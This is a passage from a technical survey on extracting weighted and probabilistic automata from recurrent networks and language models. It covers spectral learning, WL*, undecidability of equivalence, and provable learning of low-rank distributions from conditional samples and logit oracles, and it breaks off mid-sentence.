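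The second measure compares rankings. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) takes the k symbols that the automaton considers most likely, adds up the network's probabilities for them with less weight for lower ranks, and divides by the same sum for the network's own top k. Suppose the network gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With k = 2, an automaton that ranks b first and a second scores

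(0.3/log₂ 2 + 0.5/log₂ 3) / (0.5/log₂ 2 + 0.3/log₂ 3) ≈ 0.89,

and the correct order would score 1. With k = 5, about 70% of the synthetic problems scored above 0.8.

The ranking scores are more informative than the perplexity, because this version of perplexity weights each string by its probability. Ayache and colleagues replaced negative outputs with 10⁻³⁰. If a string has probability 10⁻⁶, this replacement adds only about 0.0001 to the exponent in the perplexity, so the mistake barely changes the result. On one synthetic problem, the automaton's perplexity was slightly better than the network's, although 37% of the test strings got negative values. The best ranking score on that problem, with any settings, was 0.54. Ayache and colleagues argue that negative values do little harm if they occur only on extremely unlikely strings. This is reasonable if the automaton is used to compute the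 probabilities of whole strings, but less so if it is used to predict the next symbol.

### Why a few states can be enough

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, identified a class of networks that are weighted automata exactly. In a *second-order* RNN, each new hidden value is a weighted sum of products, and each product multiplies one input value by one previous hidden value. Most such networks then apply a nonlinear activation function, but a *linear* one does not. If each symbol enters as a vector with a single 1, that 1 selects one matrix of weights, and the update becomes

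hₜ₊₁ = hₜA_σ.

A linear second-order RNN processes a symbol in the same way as a weighted automaton. Rabusseau and colleagues proved that linear second-order RNNs with n hidden values compute the same functions on strings as weighted automata with n states. They also extended spectral learning to linear networks that read vectors of real numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet.

The theorem does not cover the GRU networks in the experiments, because they are nonlinear. It does show where extraction errors can come from, since a nonlinear update can give the Hankel matrix infinite rank, even in a network with a single hidden value h. Suppose h starts at 1 and each a changes it to h/(1 + h). After n a's, the value is 1/(n + 1), so the Hankel entry for i a's followed by j a's is 1/(i + j + 1). Every square block of this matrix that starts in the top left corner is invertible, so the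 matrix has infinite rank and no weighted automaton, however large, computes the function exactly.

Yet the singular values shrink quickly. For the block with prefixes and suffixes ε, a and aa, they are about 1.408, 0.122 and 0.003. With only ε and a, the spectral method gives a two-state automaton in which each output is the previous one minus a sixth of the one before that.

| Number of a's | Network | Two-state automaton |
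|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | the same |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

The automaton is nearly correct on strings slightly longer than those used to build it, but it assigns a string of ten a's only about half the correct value. An automaton can therefore score well on short test strings and still have large relative errors on longer ones.

### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

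Ayache and colleagues' method makes no equivalence queries, so it cannot discover a missing prefix or suffix. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, added an approximate equivalence query to the algorithm based on linearly independent rows. A table filled by a neural network is almost never exactly closed, so they also made the algorithm tolerate noise by ignoring singular values below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the learner may ignore a counterexample and get the same one again, so the method lowers the threshold when a counterexample recurs.

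After any string, the network has a hidden state and the automaton has a vector of weights. If the automaton imitates the network well, one function p should translate the hidden states into the vectors. The method estimates p by regression from the strings it has already examined, and searches for a counterexample as follows:

1. Take the most promising string from a queue, which at first contains only ε.
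2. If the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least a chosen tolerance, return the string as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, check whether p still fits, and estimate it again if it does not.
4. Add the string's one-symbol extensions to the queue, unless the search has already examined enough strings with similar vectors.

Like the earlier extraction of DFAs, the method uses similarity between hidden states to guide the search, but it uses regression instead of a division into cells. It accepts the automaton if the queue runs empty. This does not prove equivalence either, because a difference may appear on a string that extends one the fourth step left out.

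Okudono and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to imitate random weighted automata. The extracted automata were accurate, especially compared with those from a simpler adaptation of the same learner, and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. For a weighted version of balanced parentheses, which no weighted automaton can compute, the extracted automaton approximated the function well up to a certain nesting depth.

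### Treating similar probabilities as equal

Weighted automata can be hard to read because each transition may mix all the states. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) instead extract a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which is in only one state at a time and always gives valid probabilities. Their algorithm, WL*, fills the observation table with the probability of each string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Two rows are *t-equal* if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t. WL* uses t-equality instead of equality to check whether the table is closed and consistent.

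Unlike equality, t-equality is not *transitive*, so x can be t-equal to y and y to z without x being t-equal to z. With t = 0.1, for example, the probability 0.2 is t-equal to both 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.1 and 0.3 are not t-equal to each other. As a result, t-equality does not divide the rows into states the way equality does in L*.

This example uses a language model with a single symbol, a, and an end mark. The table gives the probability that a string ends after each prefix. Beyond the prefixes shown, this probability alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

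| Prefix | ε | a | aa | aaa | aaaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At first WL* needs only the prefixes ε and a, because aa is t-equal to ε. The resulting two-state PDFA predicts 0.1 after aaaa, where the correct value is 0.3, so aaaa is a counterexample and all its prefixes join the table. WL* then groups them in four steps:

1. **Initial clusters.** Prefixes with t-equal rows go together. A chain of similar rows can put ε, aa and aaaa into one cluster, with a and aaa in another.
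2. **Determinism.** If a symbol leads from one cluster to several others, the cluster splits. Here nothing changes.
3. **Cliques.** Clusters split until all their members are t-equal to each other. Since ε and aaaa are not, the first cluster becomes either {ε, aa} and {aaaa}, or {ε} and {aa, aaaa}.
4. **Determinism again.** The third step may have separated the destinations of prefixes that share a cluster, so the second step has to run once more.

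If the third step produces {ε} and {aa, aaaa}, the fourth changes nothing, and the PDFA has three states. The other choice separates the destinations of a and aaa, so these two must split. That separates the destinations of ε and aa, and the PDFA ends up with five states. Both PDFAs stay within the tolerance despite their difference in size.

Each state's probabilities are averages over its prefixes, with more weight on likelier prefixes. For example, the state {aa, aaaa} ends a string with probability 0.22. Weiss and colleagues guarantee that the PDFA's predictions are within t of the network's after every prefix in the table, even if the user stops the extraction early. The guarantee applies to single predictions, and small errors multiply along a string. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.6 are t-equal for t = 0.1, but if they repeat for 20 symbols, the resulting string probabilities differ by a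 factor of 38.

### Comparing the two routes

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from LSTM networks trained on ten languages from the SPiCe prediction competition. They compared WL* with Ayache and colleagues' spectral method and with *n-grams*, which predict the next symbol from the previous n − 1 symbols. The n-gram frequencies came from five million strings sampled from each network. The error rate in the table is the share of positions at which the automaton and the network differ on the most likely next symbol, and the ranking score is NDCG with k = 5. The last row is for a probabilistic version of the even-even language, with k = 2 and a sample of 500,000 strings.

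| Language | WL*: error | Spectral: error | n-gram: error | WL*: ranking | Spectral: ranking | n-gram: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| SPiCe 1 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
| SPiCe 2 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.972 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| SPiCe 3 | 0.327 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.928 | 0.843 | 0.847 |
| SPiCe 4 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
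| SPiCe 6 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.888 |
| SPiCe 7 | 0.626 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.642 | 0.472 | 0.812 |
| SPiCe 9 | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.721 | 0.877 | 0.961 |
| SPiCe 10 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.593 | 0.400 | 0.845 |
| SPiCe 14 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.716 | 0.653 | 0.977 |
| Parity of both symbols | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.189 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

WL* beat the spectral method on eight of the ten SPiCe languages. But on the six harder ones, the n-grams did far better than both. WL* reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes on these before reaching equivalence. The n-grams do well because the next symbol in such data depends mostly on the last few symbols.

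Parity does not have this property, since a symbol anywhere in the past can change the count. WL* recovered the correct four states in under a minute. The spectral method also made no errors, but its best automata for the two measures had 44 and 17 states, so a reader would not have found the simple rule in them.

The choice of t also matters. On SPiCe 1, WL* with t = 0.1 stopped at a single state, with an error rate of 0.376. With t = 0.05, and without the thresholds that make WL* skip very unlikely continuations, it produced an automaton with 152 states and the much lower error rate shown in the table.

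### Equivalence relations instead of tolerances

Franz Mayr, Sergio Yovine and colleagues avoid the clustering problem by replacing t-equality with a true equivalence relation, which is transitive. In one version, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two distributions as equal if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall into the same interval. In other versions, they compare only the ranking of the symbols, the set of the r most likely symbols, or the set of symbols with non-zero probability.

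Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, show that much of the theory of L* carries over when next-symbol distributions are compared using an equivalence relation. Two prefixes are equivalent if their next-symbol distributions stay equivalent after every suffix. If there are finitely many classes of prefixes, the learner terminates with the smallest PDFA that is correct up to the chosen relation on distributions, and no clustering choice affects the result.

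The drawback is that the interval boundaries are arbitrary. With κ = 2, the values 0.499 and 0.501 count as different, while 0.01 and 0.49 count as equal. In the example with the single symbol a, three intervals give two states and four intervals give five states.

Carrasco and colleagues also found a model on which the tolerance approach fails. In this model, strings end with probability 0.6 after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, … a's, where the gaps keep growing, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. A one-state PDFA that always uses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. But with t = 0.15, the values 0.4 and 0.6 are not t-equal, and any two of the listed prefixes reach different values after some suffix. For instance, adding one a to the prefixes a and aaaa gives 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. No finite grouping of mutually similar prefixes therefore exists, so a learner that constructs such a grouping cannot find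 the one-state solution.

Intervals solve the problem only if their boundaries happen to fall in the right places. With κ = 3, the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 share an interval, and the learner finds the single state. But three intervals guarantee an accuracy of only 1/3. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.15 requires at least seven intervals. With seven, 0.4 and 0.6 fall in different intervals, so the learner never finishes.

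### PDFAs from a constrained GPT-2

A large language model has far too many tokens and contexts for a complete extraction. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) therefore extract only GPT-2's behaviour under restrictions. A *guide*, itself an automaton, lists the symbols allowed next at each point, and a sampling rule may keep only the most likely of these. The learner is applied to GPT-2 combined with the guide and any sampling rule.

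The restrictions set many probabilities to zero, so an ordinary learner would waste queries on strings that cannot occur. It might also separate two prefixes because of a suffix that is impossible after both. The new algorithm, Omit-Zero, ignores such suffixes. On random PDFAs with around 1,000 states, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

In one test, the guide allowed sentences saying that a man or a woman "was trained in" one of ten subjects, and the sampling rule kept the two most likely subjects. The guide's symbols are words, but GPT-2 processes *tokens*, which may be words or parts of words. Depending on the tokenizer's setting, "medicine" is either a single token that includes a leading space or, without the space, three tokens, "med", "ic" and "ine", whose probabilities the method multiplies.

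| | With leading space | Without leading space |
|---|---|---|
| Man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| Woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Anyone using the PDFA to study gender bias would reach different conclusions from the two columns, because engineering appears only for the man in the first and only for the woman in the second. The second setting also seems to give GPT-2 text whose words run together, so the first is probably closer to normal use. An extracted PDFA therefore describes the model together with its tokenizer and guide.

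Another test restricted GPT-2 to writing decimal numbers between 0 and 1. When the guide allowed only single digits, statistical tests on 10,000 samples found no difference between GPT-2 and the PDFA. When it allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the two still agreed when the numbers were sorted into 10 bins, but differed clearly with 20 bins.

### Testing states without extracting an automaton

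If the correct automaton is known, a researcher can skip extraction and test whether a model distinguishes the right states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues do this for transformers trained on sequences from a map or a game. The true DFA has one state for each street corner or board position and accepts the legal sequences of moves.

Their tests are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The *compression* test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one corner, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes prefixes that lead to different states and compares the shortest suffixes that truly distinguish the states with those that distinguish them according to the model. *Recall* is the share of the true distinguishing suffixes that the model gets right,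 and *precision* is the share of the model's distinguishing suffixes that are true ones. Two prefixes for the same state have no true distinguishing suffix, so the compression test reports only precision. Since trained models give every sequence some positive probability, the tests also need a rule for when a probability is high enough to count as acceptance.

Checking that the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Two corners may allow the same next turn and differ only in which turns are legal three moves later, so a model that confuses them can pass every one-step check. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers that do well on such checks can have far less coherent maps than their scores suggest.

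### A proposed reduction for transformers

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* aims at a general conversion. It first turns a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network and then applies spectral learning. The transformer's attention mechanism computes a weighted average. The current symbol has a *query* vector q, each symbol i so far has a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ, and the output is

h = Σ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ).

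A recurrent network can compute both sums one symbol at a time with two running totals, or *accumulators*. The paper's formulas mistakenly divide by the denominator twice, once in the update and again in the final step. For two symbols with weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2, the weighted average is 4, but the printed network returns 1. Removing the final division corrects this.

A more serious difficulty is that the accumulators work for only one query vector. When the next symbol arrives, the query changes, which changes the weight of every earlier symbol. The network has stored only the totals, so it cannot recompute them with the new weights. In the paper's one-layer model, the query depends only on the current symbol, so a separate pair of accumulators for each possible current symbol would solve this. But this model has no information about positions, so its output depends only on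 the last symbol and on how often each symbol has occurred. In a transformer with several layers, the queries in later layers depend on the whole prefix, and no fixed list of accumulators covers them all.

The second step can only approximate the result. Suppose that a and b always get equal attention, and that a has value 0 and b has value 1. After one b and n a's, the average is 1/(n + 1). The one-unit network's Hankel matrix had infinite rank because of this same function, so no weighted automaton can exactly represent even this very simple transformer.

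The proposed Hankel block is also very large, because it has a row and a column for every string up to a length limit. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so with a limit of two tokens the block would have 2.5 billion rows and more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* acknowledges that the method needs exponential computation and reports no implementation. It describes this as unavoidable for any such method, but that seems too strong, because a small block of well-chosen prefixes and suffixes can be enough. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) also shows that the Hankel matrix of a weighted automaton has a compact form as a chain of small arrays. Spectral learning takes exponentially less time if the learner has the matrix in this form.

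The paper also proposes a test of whether samples from a black box match a known weighted automaton. As stated, the test should accept whenever the distance between the two is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε. No finite sample is enough to do this for distances arbitrarily close to ε, and the procedure the test relies on only separates distances below ε/3 from those above ε. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of strings up to the length limit.

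### What no algorithm can certify

No algorithm can decide in general whether an extracted PDFA matches its network on every string. In 2018, Yining Chen and colleagues showed that equivalence between two recurrent language models is undecidable, even if each has a single layer, rational weights and the common ReLU activation function. It is also undecidable whether a network's string probabilities add up to one, and whether any smaller network is equivalent to it. In 2020, Reda Marzouk and Colin de la Higuera extended the equivalence result to comparisons between such a network and a PDFA or weighted automaton.

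A hidden value with unlimited precision can store an unlimited amount of information in its digits, enough for the network to simulate any computer program. Such a network could run one step of a program for each symbol it reads and keep its next-symbol probabilities the same unless the program halts, at which point it changes them. This network is equivalent to a one-state PDFA if and only if the program never halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it is equivalent to a one-state PDFA.

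Several assumptions make the problem decidable. Real networks have finite precision, so they have finitely many hidden states. But 100 hidden values of 16 bits each allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations, and the shortest string on which the network differs from a ten-state PDFA might have about that many symbols. A limit on string length leaves finitely many strings to check, but Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that deciding exact equivalence is still EXP-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time.

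An algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any string, provided the network's string probabilities add up to one. It lists strings until those left over have a total probability below ε under both models. No remaining string can then differ in probability by more than ε, so the largest difference among the listed strings is accurate to within ε. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that approximating this largest difference is NP-hard even over a finite set of strings, and their argument also applies to finite precision. The measure is also weak, since long strings have tiny probabilities under both models and their differences have little effect on it.

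Sampling is practical and gives a PAC-style guarantee. Weiss and colleagues allowed 500 samples per equivalence query. If 500 independent strings from the network contain no counterexample to a PDFA chosen beforehand, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of the strings the network generates contain one. This bound gives no assurance about strings the network rarely generates, such as unusual prompts written by a user.

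## From membership queries to copying language models with conditional samples

No algorithm can certify that an automaton matches a language model on every string. For certain classes of models, though, several recent algorithms provably learn a copy that almost always behaves like the model. They treat the model as a probability distribution over strings of a fixed length T and learn it by querying the model for what follows prefixes they choose.

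The usual measure of success is the *total variation distance* between the model's distribution Pr and the copy's distribution Q:

½ · Σ |Pr[x] − Q[x]|,

where the sum runs over all strings x of length T. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of strings. If the distance is 0.01, then no property of a string, such as containing a certain word, is more than one percentage point more common in one than in the other. Large mistakes on very rare strings hardly count.

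The learner has one of the two oracles that Kakade and colleagues defined. One returns the exact probability Pr[f|h] of a continuation f given a prefix h, and the other returns a random continuation of h. Here, continuations always run to the end of the string.

For each t, we can imagine a matrix with a row for every prefix of t symbols, a column for every continuation, and the entry Pr[f|h]. Its rows are rows of the Hankel matrix, each divided by the probability of its prefix. The distribution has rank r if none of these matrices has a rank above r. An HMM with n hidden states has rank at most n, so an algorithm for low-rank distributions also covers HMMs. The parts of L* have the following counterparts:

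| L* | Learning a low-rank distribution |
|---|---|
| row of yes-or-no answers for a prefix | distribution of continuations after the prefix |
| a row unlike all the others gives a new state | a row that is not a weighted sum of the others gives a new stored prefix |
| stored prefixes, at least one for each state | for each length, a set of prefixes whose rows span all the other rows |
| transition to the next state | weights that express the row of a stored prefix plus one symbol through the stored rows of the next length |
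| equivalence query | random strings from the model, compared with the learner's predictions |

### Noisy parity

Random samples alone are not enough, even for some simple low-rank distributions. In *noisy parity*, the first T − 1 bits are uniformly random and the last bit is a label. The label is 1 if a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, but noise flips it with probability α. A PDFA with two states for each position can generate these strings, because it only has to track the parity of the subset's bits so far.

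Without noise, each sample gives a linear equation for the secret subset, and slightly more than T samples usually determine it. With 10% noise, about one equation in ten is wrong, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset. Looking at a few bits at a time does not help, because the label looks like a fair coin unless the statistics include every secret bit. The method of Hsu and colleagues uses only the first three symbols of each string, so it learns nothing about a longer secret.

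A learner with the conditional sampling oracle can test each bit separately. It submits a prefix of T − 1 bits with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and the oracle returns the label. Without noise, the label would be 1 exactly when bit i belongs to the secret subset. At 10% noise, the learner can ask 50 times and take the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the majority is wrong with probability at most

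e^(−2 · 50 · 0.4²) = e^(−16) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

For 100 bits, 5,000 queries find the whole subset with a failure probability of about 0.00001.

This trick works only because the learner knows the target is a parity. Kakade and colleagues asked whether conditional samples also help with HMMs in general, and describe their answer as a generalisation of L*.

### Learning from exact probabilities

Their first theorem concerns the stronger oracle and, for simplicity, binary strings. A learner that can ask for exact conditional probabilities and draw random strings from the model can learn any distribution of rank r. With probability at least 1 − δ, its copy is within total variation distance ε, and the running time is polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The algorithm works as follows:

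1. For each length, store one prefix and one suffix.
2. Fill in the table of exact probabilities for each length, and compute a matrix for each symbol and position. The products of these matrices predict the probability of any string.
3. Draw random strings from the model and compare the predictions with the exact probabilities.
4. If a prediction is wrong, find a position where it is right up to that point but wrong one symbol later. Store the part of the string before that position as a new prefix, add a suffix that exposes the error, and return to step 2. If all the predictions are right, stop.

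Each error raises the rank of one table by one, so there can be at most rT errors. Beimel and colleagues' algorithm for weighted automata also adds one prefix and one suffix in this way, but it gets its counterexamples from a teacher, whereas the third step here finds them by random testing.

Passing these random tests shows only that the copy's next-symbol probabilities are probably accurate after most prefixes that the model generates. If the average error for each symbol is at most γ, the total variation distance between the model and the copy is at most (T + 1)kγ/2 for an alphabet of k symbols. With 100 binary symbols and γ = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.01.

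### Learning from samples, and the fidelity condition

With the conditional sampling oracle, the learner cannot fill in such tables directly, because most long continuations are too rare for it to estimate their probabilities by counting samples. In noisy parity, for example, there are only two kinds of prefix at each length, those with an even number of 1s among the secret bits so far and those with an odd number. At 10% noise, the total variation distance between their continuation distributions is 0.8. But with 50 bits to go, the probability of any single continuation differs between the two by less than 10⁻¹⁴.

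Kakade and colleagues therefore compare ratios. For a stored prefix b and any prefix x of the same length, they estimate the overlap

s(b, x) = Σ Pr[f|b] · Pr[f|x] / d(f),

where the sum runs over all continuations f, and d(f) is the average probability of f after the stored prefixes. The overlap is also the average of Pr[f|b]/d(f) when f is a random continuation of x. This ratio is never larger than the number of stored prefixes, so an average over samples is informative. To calculate it for a sampled f, the learner estimates the probability of each symbol in turn and multiplies the results. It leaves out continuations that contain a very unlikely symbol, since these contribute little.

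Suppose the learner of noisy parity has stored one prefix of each kind. The ratio is 1.8 if the label at the end of f is the more likely one after b, and 0.2 otherwise. A prefix's overlap with itself is then 0.9 · 1.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 1.64, and its overlap with the other prefix is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1.8 = 0.36. These values do not depend on the number of remaining bits, so the learner can tell the two kinds of prefix apart at any length.

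The learner finds the weights for its matrices by solving linear equations in these overlaps, which works only if no relevant singular value is too small. The second theorem expresses this as a condition on the *fidelity* of the distribution. A distribution has fidelity Δ if it meets two conditions for every length. First, the rows of some set of at most 1/Δ prefixes span all the other rows. Second, when d(f) is the average over this set, the matrix of overlaps between all prefixes, with each prefix weighted by its probability, has no non-zero eigenvalue below Δ. (The eigenvalues of this matrix are its singular values.) The time needed is then polynomial in 1/Δ, r, T, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

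If the fidelity is high, the learner does not have to search for prefixes. Randomly sampling them from the model is enough, although the proof uses on the order of 1/Δ⁸ prefixes for each length. With n stored prefixes, the proof's bound for estimating one overlap to within γ is on the order of n¹⁰k²T⁴/γ⁶ samples. For ten prefixes, binary strings of 100 symbols and γ = 0.1, this is 4 × 10²⁴, before constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that the number of samples grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but it does not describe a practical attack.

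At 10% noise, noisy parity has a fidelity of at least 0.32 at any length. The fidelity condition also covers the HMMs that Hsu and colleagues could learn from random samples, and some HMMs with more hidden states than symbols.

But a distribution with low fidelity can still be easy to copy. For example, a distribution might output 41 random bits, except that the last bit is always 1 after one secret 40-bit prefix, the password from earlier sections. This prefix has its own row but a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁰, so the fidelity is at most about one millionth. Yet a copy that outputs 41 random bits is within total variation distance 10⁻¹² of the original, so a learner judged by that distance can ignore the password.

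Kakade and colleagues had no evidence that distributions with low fidelity were hard to learn, and they left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for every low-rank distribution. They could find suitable prefixes without the fidelity condition, but they needed it to prove that small errors in the matrices do not grow out of control along the string.

### Two repairs for noisy answers

Liu and Moitra solved the open problem. For any distribution of rank r over an alphabet of k symbols, and any permitted error η, their algorithm produces a copy within total variation distance η with probability at least 1 − η. The number of conditional samples it uses is polynomial in r, k, T and 1/η. The copy can generate any number of strings without further queries. Unlike L*, which has no protection against noisy answers, the new algorithm has two safeguards.

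The first concerns which prefixes to store. A learner in the style of L* keeps any prefix whose row is linearly independent of the earlier ones, but independent rows can be almost the same. Suppose one binary symbol remains, and the stored rows are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49). To write the row (0.9, 0.1) as a weighted sum of these, the learner needs the weights −39 and 40. If each stored probability has an error of 0.001, the result can be off by 0.079.

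The rows (0.50, 0.50) and (0.9, 0.1) are a better choice, because the third row is 0.975 times the first plus 0.025 times the second. A set of rows is a *barycentric spanner* if every other row is a linear combination of them with weights between −1 and 1. One always exists, because the set of r rows that spans the largest volume is a barycentric spanner. If another row needed a weight of 2 on one of the rows in this set, replacing that row with it would double the volume, which is already the largest possible.

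Liu and Moitra look for an approximate spanner among a random sample of prefixes, using a sample of their continuations. The spanner might not cover some rare prefixes, but these add little to the total variation distance. The learner therefore does not need the fidelity condition, which requires every relevant direction to show up clearly in the overlaps.

The second safeguard applies when the copy generates a string. After each symbol, the copy expresses the current prefix as a weighted sum of stored prefixes, then converts this into a sum of the stored prefixes of the next length. Repeated conversions can make the weights and errors grow exponentially, so the copy must replace its current estimate w with a nearby distribution whose weights are bounded. The true distribution z also has weights that are at least approximately bounded, but z is unknown.

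Choosing the nearest distribution in the ordinary sense can double the error. Suppose there are four possible continuations, and w gives each a probability of 0.25. The permitted distributions are all the mixtures of (0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15). Every mixture is equally near w, with absolute differences that add up to 0.2. If the first distribution is the true one and the second is chosen for the copy, the error rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A hundred such doublings would multiply the error by about 10³⁰.

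Liu and Moitra instead minimise the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(z‖w) = Σ zᵢ ln(zᵢ/wᵢ).

In the example, the minimum is the halfway mixture (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and the divergence of the true distribution from the estimate falls from 0.041 to 0.021. If the set of permitted distributions is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members, this step never increases the divergence of any member from the estimate. A small approximation error remains at each step, and these errors add up instead of multiplying.

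However, the copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates, while a weighted automaton needs only one matrix multiplication.

### From probabilities to logits

Modern language models do not have low rank in this sense. Hardly any long continuation has a noticeable probability both after a line from a recipe and after a line from a contract. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the rows of randomly sampled prefixes barely overlap, so there can be no useful linear relations between them.

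The rank can be much lower if the table contains *logits*, here the logarithms of the next-token probabilities minus their average over the vocabulary. Suppose a model outputs 20 random bits and then repeats them, copying each bit correctly with probability 0.99. The 2²⁰ possible 20-bit prefixes have linearly independent rows of continuation probabilities, so the rank of the probability table is more than a million. But the logit of a 1 in the i-th copied position is 2.3 if the i-th bit was 1, and −2.3 if it was 0. Each row of logits is therefore a sum of 20 fixed patterns with plus or minus signs, and the logit matrix for these prefixes has rank 20.

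In the *logit matrix*, each row stands for a prefix h and each column for a suffix f together with one further token z. Each entry is the model's logit for z after hf. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has rank above d. WL* fills its table almost the same way, but with probabilities instead of logits.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) introduced this measure and identified the machines that correspond to it. A model of logit rank d keeps a hidden vector of d numbers and, for each token it reads, multiplies the vector by that token's matrix. A weighted automaton reads a string the same way, but this model computes logits from the vector and turns them into probabilities with an exponential function. Jakob Foerster and colleagues had proposed such networks in 2017 as a recurrent architecture that is easy to interpret.

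For single next tokens, low rank follows from the architecture. A transformer computes its logits from a final vector whose length is the model's width, so the matrix of next-token logits cannot have a higher rank than that width, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the next-token distributions in real text also fit a low-rank description. A matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the largest model tested, came much closer to them than the trained model did. It is not yet known whether this would hold for a larger sample of text.

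Golowich and colleagues found approximately low-rank logit matrices in a wide range of language models, using up to 10,000 prefixes and as many suffixes, though the bottleneck does not explain low rank over longer continuations. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in training.

### The logit oracle and the learning guarantee

Models of low logit rank are no easier to learn from random samples, since noisy parity has a logit rank of only 2. The later paper therefore gives the learner a *logit oracle*, which returns the log probability of every possible next token after any sequence of tokens the learner chooses. Some commercial interfaces provide this information.

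Conditional samples are a poor substitute for logits because logits can depend on very rare tokens. Suppose there are two tokens, with logits (40, 0) after one prefix and (40, 20) after another, ignoring the averages. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first prefix and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the second, so a learner that samples will practically never see it. But the difference matters if another row of the matrix is one fortieth of one of these rows, because that row would be either (1, 0) or (1, 0.5), which give the second token probabilities of 0.27 and 0.38.

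The theorem states that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model whose logit matrices are close enough to matrices of rank d. The errors only need to be small on average over text that the model produces. A matrix that fits typical text may be badly wrong on unusual strings, so every query joins the beginning of one string sampled from the model, a single arbitrary token and a passage from another sampled string. Liu and Moitra's algorithm has no such safeguard and may submit strings that the model would almost never generate.

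The algorithm stores a set of suffixes for each position and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample prefixes from the model and choose an approximate barycentric spanner, comparing the prefixes only on the stored suffixes.
2. Sample new strings from the model. For each position, look for bounded weights that express every prefix of the string through the stored prefixes.
3. Check whether these weights also predict the logits for suffixes that are not yet stored.
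4. If a prediction is wrong, store that suffix and start again. If all the predictions are accurate, stop.

In the second step, the algorithm finds the weights at all positions simultaneously by solving a *linear program*, a type of problem with efficient solution methods. It cannot use Liu and Moitra's projection because it would have to exponentiate the sums of logits first, and the problem would no longer be convex. The algorithm does not carry the weights forward from one position to the next, so they cannot grow exponentially. The copy solves a similar linear program for every token it generates.

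It remains open whether conditional samples could replace the logit oracle in general. They can if no logit is too large, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the largest logit. Some services let users raise the *temperature*, a number that divides all logits before sampling. At a high enough temperature, rare tokens appear often enough for the learner to estimate their logits, and it can then multiply the estimates by the temperature to recover the original values. With this option, conditional samples are sufficient, and the number required remains polynomial.

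### How closely real models fit the theorem

Golowich and colleagues tested the assumption on OLMo2-1b, an open language model. They generated 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 suffixes of up to 20 tokens from the model, computed the logit matrix and approximated it with matrices of rank 5 to 500. The average error hardly changed when they used only half or a quarter of the entries. This is evidence that the approximation would also hold for matrices much too large to compute in full.

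The error fell slowly, roughly as d^(−0.1). An increase from rank 5 to rank 500 therefore reduces it by only 37%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires an error below about

1/(T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴),

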